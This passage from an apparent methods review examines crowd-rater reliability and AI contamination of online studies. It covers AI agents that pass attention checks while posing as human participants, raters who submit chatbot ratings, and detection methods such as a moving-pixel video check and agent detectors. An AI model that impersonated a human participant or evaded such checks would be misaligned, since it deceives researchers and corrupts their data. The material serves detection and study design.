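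Haq and colleagues' result is therefore not inevitable. Machine translation had improved by 2022, which makes the remaining differences harder to see, and reference translations vary in how literal they are. Probably the reference led workers to mark down free translations, and they lacked the skill to notice when that was unfair.

### Crowd workers and experts

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) compared crowd workers with professional translators. In WMT's 2020 contest, crowd workers whose ratings had passed quality control ranked a human translation from Chinese into English last of nine. Professional translators who marked every error ranked both human translations of the same texts well above every machine translation.

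This comparison has the usual problem that the contest's raters judged translations against a reference, while the professionals judged them against the Chinese original. But Freitag and colleagues also had separate groups of crowd workers and professionals score translations on the same 0-to-6 scale, with the original text beside each translation. This table shows some of the average scores.

| Translation | Crowd workers | Professional translators |
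|---|---|---|
| English to German: best human | 5.31 | 5.16 |
| English to German: human paraphrase | 5.04 | 4.32 |
| English to German: best machine | 5.11 | 3.95 |
| English to German: worst machine | 4.85 | 3.32 |
| Chinese to English: first human | 5.09 | 4.34 |
| Chinese to English: second human | 5.03 | 4.29 |
| Chinese to English: best machine | 5.04 | 4.03 |
| Chinese to English: worst machine | 4.83 | 3.89 |

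For English to German, the crowd and the professionals both gave their highest scores to the same human translation. The crowd put it only 0.20 points above the machine system that the professionals rated best, while the professionals put it 1.21 points above. The crowd rated the human paraphrase, which experts had deliberately worded as freely as possible, below that machine system. For Chinese to English, the crowd could barely tell human translations from machine translations.

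Random clicking can't explain these ratings, because people who clicked at random on a scale from 0 to 6 would average about 3, and these workers averaged about 5. Some may have given nearly everything a 5 or 6 without reading closely, which good checks would catch. Others may have read every sentence and not noticed the mistranslations. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) describes an earlier study of 11 languages in which crowd workers gave machine translations higher scores than professionals did and made very few corrections when asked to improve them, which suggests the second explanation.

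*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) reports a similar comparison with stories of up to 150 words. English teachers rated human stories above those by GPT-2, an early language model. MTurk workers who saw only one kind of story at a time gave both about the same average scores, even though the researchers required workers to have an approval rate above 90% and at least 1,000 approved tasks, and to be in an English-speaking country.

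Many of those workers had plainly not read the stories. The platform reported that one of them averaged six minutes per story, but this included time when the task was open in another tab. The worker's real median was 13 seconds, about a quarter of the time the fastest teacher took.

But inattention wasn't the only problem, because the workers did better when the researchers showed them the human and machine stories side by side, rating the human stories significantly higher. A rater who sees only GPT-2's stories doesn't know how good the human ones are, and may well give the best of those they see a 5. Showing both kinds of story gives raters a standard of comparison, which an attention check can't provide.

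Training may help for the same reason. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021) finds that untrained MTurk workers mostly judged how fluent a text was, and recommends showing them examples so that they know what to expect and how carefully to read. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) reports that crowd workers can judge some qualities of a summary but find others, such as its usefulness, very hard to judge.

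Crowd workers and experts sometimes have different ideas of the quality they are rating. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared crowd workers' and trained experts' ratings of how empathic people's messages were. Across 21 aspects of empathy, the median agreement between the two groups was 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The crowd workers gave higher average ratings on 18 of the 21. The researchers think the workers lacked training in the theories behind the scales and paid more attention to what the writer seemed to intend than to what the message expressed.

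Whether disagreement with experts means the crowd's ratings are worse depends on what the researchers want to know. Translators are better judges of whether a translation is accurate. But if the question is whether a virtual character's gestures look natural, ordinary viewers' opinions are the ones that count, and a professional animator who notices more faults may predict their reactions less well. In that case, disagreement with experts doesn't show that the ratings are bad, and researchers need another standard, such as whether a new group of raters would reach the same result.

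### What exclusion does to the results

Excluding careless raters reduces noise but also shrinks the sample. Suppose 100 people take part in a preference study and 20 of them click at random. Their answers shrink the measured difference between the models to 80% of its true size, so the study is about as informative as one with 64 attentive raters (100 × 0.8²). If checks remove exactly those 20 people, 80 attentive raters remain, which is better. If the checks also remove 20 attentive people, 60 remain, and the study is slightly less likely to detect a difference than if nobody had been excluded.

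Even then, exclusion gives a more accurate estimate of how large the difference is. Researchers can also replace the people they exclude, which costs money but avoids the loss of precision.

The largest test of how excluding people who fail attention checks changes results comes from survey experiments. Lundmark and colleagues repeated 20 experiments five times each, but one laboratory had deleted the data of everyone who failed, which left 66 of the 100 data collections to analyze. These covered 194,433 people, of whom 40% failed, and the pass rate in a single collection ranged from 34% to 87%.

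| Who is in the analysis | Average treatment effect |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.05 |
| Only people who passed | 0.06 |
| Only people who failed | 0.02 |

The treatments had about three times as much effect on people who passed as on people who failed. Yet excluding the people who failed hardly changed the conclusions. The number of significant effects stayed at 57 out of 66, because two became significant and two stopped being so.

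Many of the people who failed had evidently paid some attention. Among people who failed, 22 effects were significant in the expected direction and five in the opposite direction. In 41 of the 66 collections, the treatment effect did not differ significantly between people who passed and people who failed.

These studies averaged nearly 3,000 people per collection, so they could exclude 40% of them and still have large samples. In a gesture study with 60 raters, researchers might miss a real difference if they excluded the same share, or report a false one if they kept a few careless raters.

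Lundmark found the clearest separation with manipulation checks, which asked people what they had read in the experiment. The treatment effect was 0.08 larger among those who answered correctly, about twice the figure for blunt instructions. Asking people whether their own data should be used did not separate them significantly. In a rating study, the nearest equivalent to a manipulation check is a content question about the clip.

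However, excluding people who fail a manipulation check can make the groups in an experiment no longer comparable. If one version of a text is more memorable than the other, more of its readers will pass and stay in the sample. A rating study would have the same problem if each rater saw only one model and the checks were in that model's videos. Lively gestures might distract more people from a written message than dull ones, and the checks would then exclude different kinds of people for different models. Having every rater judge every model largely avoids this problem.

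Excluding careless raters can change the scores considerably when there are many of them. Karpinska and colleagues removed workers whose median time per story was under 40 seconds, which took out 42% of the ratings on average and as many as 72% in one experiment. In one run with human stories, the average coherence score rose from 3.92 to 4.33, while the score for enjoyment barely changed. When workers needed a 99% approval rate and 10,000 approved tasks to take part, the 40-second cutoff still removed 35% of the ratings.

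#### Who is left

Raters who pass may also differ from the group that started. Some researchers avoid attention checks because of evidence that they exclude too many young and less educated people. In the YouGov experiment, formatting led people with small screens to fail, and in the survey by Saravanos and colleagues, people with less experience of the technology were more likely to fail. People in these groups are not necessarily careless, and they might judge a virtual character or a synthetic voice differently from other raters.

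Karpinska and colleagues give an idea of how much the choice of raters can affect scores. When they recruited only from countries where English is not the main language and kept the other requirements unchanged, the average coherence score for the same human-written stories was 3.45. In three runs with workers from English-speaking countries, it was between 3.92 and 4.11. Those workers may have understood the stories better, but the score changed because the researchers changed who could take part.

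Excluding only a few raters usually has little effect on a comparison of models. Suppose half of the raters play video games and prefer model A 70% of the time, while the other half are evenly split, so that A's overall share is 60%. If 95% of the gamers and 75% of the others pass the checks, A's share among those who pass is 61%. But when a filter removes about 80% of the raters, as it did for Haq and colleagues, it can distort the comparison much more. If 30% of the gamers and 10% of the others pass, gamers make up three quarters of the remaining raters and A's share rises to 65%, even if every rater was paying attention.

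## Raters who use AI, and AI agents posing as raters

A rater can pass every attention check and still submit ratings that a chatbot chose, and in some online sessions there may be no person at the screen. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) describes AI use in online studies as a continuum. At one end, people get help with part of a task, such as wording an answer. Further along, a person can stay at the screen but let a chatbot make the judgements. At the other end, people leave the whole study to an agent, which is software that uses a language model to operate a web browser.

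### What a passed check shows

A rater who watches the videos, scores them and then asks a chatbot to polish a written comment has still given their own ratings. Passing an attention check means as much for this rater as for anyone else, but the comment is no longer evidence of care. A chatbot's answer would also pass the nonsense filter that Street and colleagues relied on, even if the rater had answered everything else carelessly.

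A rater who uses a chatbot to score clips may still do the attention checks themselves. They might see a message over one clip, set the slider to 15 as instructed, and let the chatbot score the other clips. Passing shows that they were watching when the message appeared, but not that the scores are theirs. Passing a gold stimulus doesn't show this either, because a chatbot that can tell clean speech from noisy speech would also give an acceptable score.

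When an AI agent completes a session alone, a passed check shows only that the agent could handle that check. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) showed that AI agents now pass conventional text checks almost every time.

### A chatbot's preferences reported as human ones

Raters who submit a chatbot's choices pull a preference result towards those choices, while random clicking pulls it towards 50%. Suppose people choose gesture model A with probability p, a chatbot chooses it with probability q, and the chatbot supplies a share m of all choices. Model A's observed share is then (1 − m)p + mq. If people have no preference and the chatbot picks model A 90% of the time, model A gets 54% when the chatbot supplies a tenth of the choices and 63% when it supplies a third. A larger sample would narrow the confidence interval around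 these figures without correcting the bias.

Agreement among raters could also rise, because people who consult the same chatbot tend to submit similar answers. Researchers would normally take higher agreement as a good sign, but here they would unknowingly be paying for another automatic measure, which human ratings are meant to avoid.

Testing how well an AI model agrees with people becomes circular if those people used AI to produce their ratings. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this effect with 410 Prolific annotators, who read excerpts from community conversations and chose which themes from a list applied to each. Some saw no suggestions, while others saw themes suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1. Those who saw suggestions adopted many of them, which significantly changed the overall distribution of labels. When the researchers used these labels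 as the correct answers, the AI models' measured performance rose significantly.

The checks did not reveal this influence. Along with 20 excerpts, each annotator labeled two more that tested basic understanding, chosen because nearly everyone in an earlier exercise had given them the same label. Annotators failed 11.6% of these checks overall, and the rate did not change significantly when they had suggestions. Easy items are a poor test of influence because the person and the AI model will probably give the same answer anyway. Speed did not reveal the influence either. Annotators in the main set of experiments averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and between 66 and 79 seconds with them, although an extra question about the suggestions may explain part of the increase.

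In this experiment, the researchers supplied the suggestions, and the annotators labelled human conversations rather than rating generated output. The size of the effect may therefore differ for a rater who privately asks a chatbot which of two animations looks more natural.

### How often people use AI

Most estimates come from surveys, and they vary widely. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, recruited 250 people in July and August 2025 for several versions of a survey about drones and privacy. They flagged anyone who reported using AI or whose copying and pasting suggested it. In the basic five-minute version, they flagged 8% of participants on Prolific (4 of 50) and 83.7% on MTurk (41 of 49), although both groups needed an approval rate above 98%.

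Xu and Malkin had no ground truth for who had used AI. Some people may paste answers they wrote elsewhere, and some of the MTurk workers who reported AI use may have been clicking at random. The definition of AI use also included people who only wanted help with their grammar. The survey therefore can't show how many people would let a chatbot choose a rating.

Of the flagged participants, 67.4% passed a multiple-choice comprehension check, compared with 90.9% of the others. Current chatbots answered the same question correctly when the researchers tested them. Xu and Malkin suspect that some participants used AI for the written answers and then clicked carelessly through the rest. If so, an ordinary check can still catch some people who use AI.

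However, this comparison is largely between MTurk and Prolific, because 41 of the 46 flagged participants came from MTurk and 145 of the 153 others came from Prolific. MTurk had a long record of poor data, so its workers might have done worse on the check even if none had used AI.

#### Direct observation on Prolific

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) has much better evidence about what people on Prolific do. It uses the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly. The researchers looked for conversations that took place during a study and supplied part of an answer. The records covered 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026.

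Most of these people (68%) had used ChatGPT in at least one study, but it contributed to only 1% of submissions, and the researchers detected no increase over the three years. Just 21 people were responsible for 64% of the assisted submissions. The true rate of AI use could be higher, because three quarters of the participants also used other AI services that the researchers couldn't observe. It could also be lower across Prolific as a whole, because the researchers selected regular ChatGPT users.

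Assistance also extended to answers in a fixed format, such as a choice, a rating or an exact answer. About 53% of assisted submissions, or about one in 190 of all submissions, included this kind of help. Sehgal and colleagues don't give a separate figure for studies in which people rate generated output.

If 1% of sessions were AI-assisted, a study with 60 raters would have a 45% chance of including at least one, but only about a 2% chance of including three or more. A few assisted sessions would rarely change which model wins. Text evaluations are probably more exposed than evaluations of gesture or speech. Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, puts text-rich tasks at the highest risk, and Xu and Malkin cite an estimate that 33% to 46% of MTurk workers used AI when asked to summarise text. Raters of machine translations or stories also work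 with text, although they usually give scores instead of writing.

#### How many agents there are

Researchers disagree about how many AI agents take part in online surveys. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, which compared ten platforms, reports that 11% to 16% of MTurk responses triggered its agent detection, compared with 1% or less on every other platform. The flagged MTurk responses were mostly low quality and looked more like the work of older scripted bots than of AI agents. When the researchers ran three AI chatbots through the same survey, the chatbots did better than people on nearly all measures, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026).

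*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026) is much less reassuring. It used several tests that separated people from three AI agents. Across seven online platforms, between 6% and 41% of participants failed them, compared with only 2.4% of people tested in person. Some of the online failures could come from careless people rather than agents, because in-person participants may try harder than the average online worker. The two projects also used different tests and platforms, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

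The lower estimates depend on a detector made by Prolific, which also funded the study. In validation, the detector flagged all 125 surveys completed by agents and none of the 124 completed by people. With samples of this size, either error rate could be as high as about 2.4%. Westwood told Retraction Watch that outsiders can't verify the results because Prolific has not given them access to the detector.

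Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that completing one survey is much easier than operating undetected on a platform for months. An agent would need a believable account history, and platforms such as Prolific and CloudResearch also look for suspicious devices and patterns across studies. The distinction is reasonable, though two of the five authors have worked for or advised Prolific. The distinction matters less if a genuine participant with an established account uses an agent for a single study.

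### Whether checks inside video and sound still help

Checks inside a stimulus have a potential advantage because whoever passes them must be able to process the video or sound. The clearest evidence comes from *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (Bleeker and Gotsch, 2025), which describes a video check that makes a number and its background from the same random black and white pixels. The number is invisible in a still frame, but people can see it when it moves differently from the background.

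On Prolific, 181 of 182 managers typed the correct number from the video, taking 10.7 seconds on average, including time to read the instructions. The researchers also gave the video to GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times each. Neither model found the number in any attempt, and explaining how the check worked did not help.

All the attempts used the same number, 243, so they show more about one video than about video checks in general. Even if the ten attempts with each model were independent, ten failures would be compatible with a success rate of up to 26%. The models are also old now, and by August 2026 Sehgal and colleagues were using GPT-5.6 for their analysis. Bleeker and Gotsch expect researchers to need harder versions once AI models can solve this one. Rilla and colleagues also warn that tasks that current models fail may offer only temporary protection.

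The result doesn't carry over to the written messages in GENEA-style checks, which are meant to be easy to read. They test whether a person is watching and were not designed to keep AI out. The four-number video check in the study by Celebi and colleagues is a little more demanding because it requires the whole sequence, but any pass rate for the AI agents they tested would soon be out of date.

Agents can also do more than fill in questionnaires. Link, Özüdoğru and colleagues had an agent complete a maze task, a reading experiment in which people build a sentence by repeatedly choosing the word that fits. The agent's data closely resembled human data on standard measures, although a trained classifier could tell them apart. The material was text, and there seem to be no comparable experiments with spoken instructions, identical pairs or gold stimuli. There also seem to be no tests of agents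 in full sessions of rating generated gesture or speech.

Even if no AI could pass the check by Bleeker and Gotsch, a person could watch the moving pixels, type the number correctly and then let a chatbot choose the ratings. Passing the check is good evidence that a human was present for about ten seconds, but it can't show whose opinion the ratings express.

### What platforms and researchers can add

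Prolific has offered a check for AI use in written answers since May 2025, according to its *Authenticity checks*, and later added a detector for AI agents. The check on written answers doesn't help when raters only click and move sliders. The agent detector works in those sessions, but it doesn't cover a person who asks a chatbot what ratings to give.

CloudResearch tries to detect AI agents from mouse movements and timing, which a rating session produces. The company claims 100% accuracy under current conditions and is backing a $50,000 contest, run independently by MIT, to build an agent that escapes detection. The contest could provide useful evidence, since Lin writes that nobody has independently validated the platforms' countermeasures against people trying to defeat them.

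The Survey Data Quality Lab tracks similar signals across platforms, including whether participants typed their answers and whether several responses came from the same device. Researchers could use the typing measures in a rating study by adding a short open question. This would mostly catch raters who use AI for everything, since others may type the comment by hand but ask a chatbot for the scores.

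Xu and Malkin recommend asking people not to use AI and then asking at the end whether they did. On Prolific, 8% of participants were flagged without the request and none with it, but with 50 people in each group the difference was not significant. The request had a clearer effect on AI agents, which the researchers tested in February 2026. Anthropic's Claude agent completed 17 of 30 runs of the basic survey and none of 30 when the survey asked for human answers. Perplexity's agent went from 21 completed runs to seven, and Google's Gemini agent completed none in either version. Across all versions, the agents reported AI use in 61 of the 63 surveys they completed. Later agents, or agents given different instructions, may behave differently.

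These requests could also change how raters behave. Rilla and colleagues point out that drawing attention to AI may make people suspicious, and that some may put in less effort if they believe everyone else is cheating. Researchers haven't established whether these reactions affect ratings of generated output.

The financial deterrent is also weak. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 AI-assisted submissions that had a payment decision and came from studies that explicitly prohibited AI, and all 60 participants were paid. Sehgal and colleagues recommend that platforms combine evidence about each worker across studies, because a few people account for most of the AI use and a single research team sees too little of any one person to do this itself.

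#### Comparing raters with a chatbot

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a method that works on ratings and choices without any written text. The researchers get a chatbot's answers to the same items, group the items by the chatbot's answer, and check whether each rater's answers contain information that the chatbot's don't.

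In a preference task, a rater's score uses only the pairs in which the chatbot chose model A. It is how often the rater's answer matches another rater's on the same pair, minus how often it matches another rater's answer on a different pair. Someone who copies the chatbot always answers "A" on these pairs, so their answers match another rater's about equally often in both cases, and their score is about zero.

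Suppose that attentive people choose A 90% of the time in half of these pairs and are evenly split in the other half, so they choose A 70% of the time overall. Two attentive raters then give the same answer 66% of the time on the same pair and 58% of the time across different pairs, for a score of 0.08. The person who copies the chatbot agrees with an attentive rater 70% of the time, more often than attentive raters agree with each other, but scores zero. Removing the raters who disagree most with the others could therefore remove attentive raters and keep the person who copies the chatbot.

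Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested the method on two sets of human labels with simulated cheats added, and it was the most robust of the methods they compared. It works best against people who copy a chatbot's answer or click at random on some items. Someone who forms an opinion and then combines it with the chatbot's is much harder to detect. The method also relies on attentive raters agreeing about something that the chatbot misses. If they hardly agree, as with the vague questions about images that Otani and colleagues tested, attentive raters will also score close to zero. One rater's 15 choices are too few to reliably show even the 0.08 difference in the example above.
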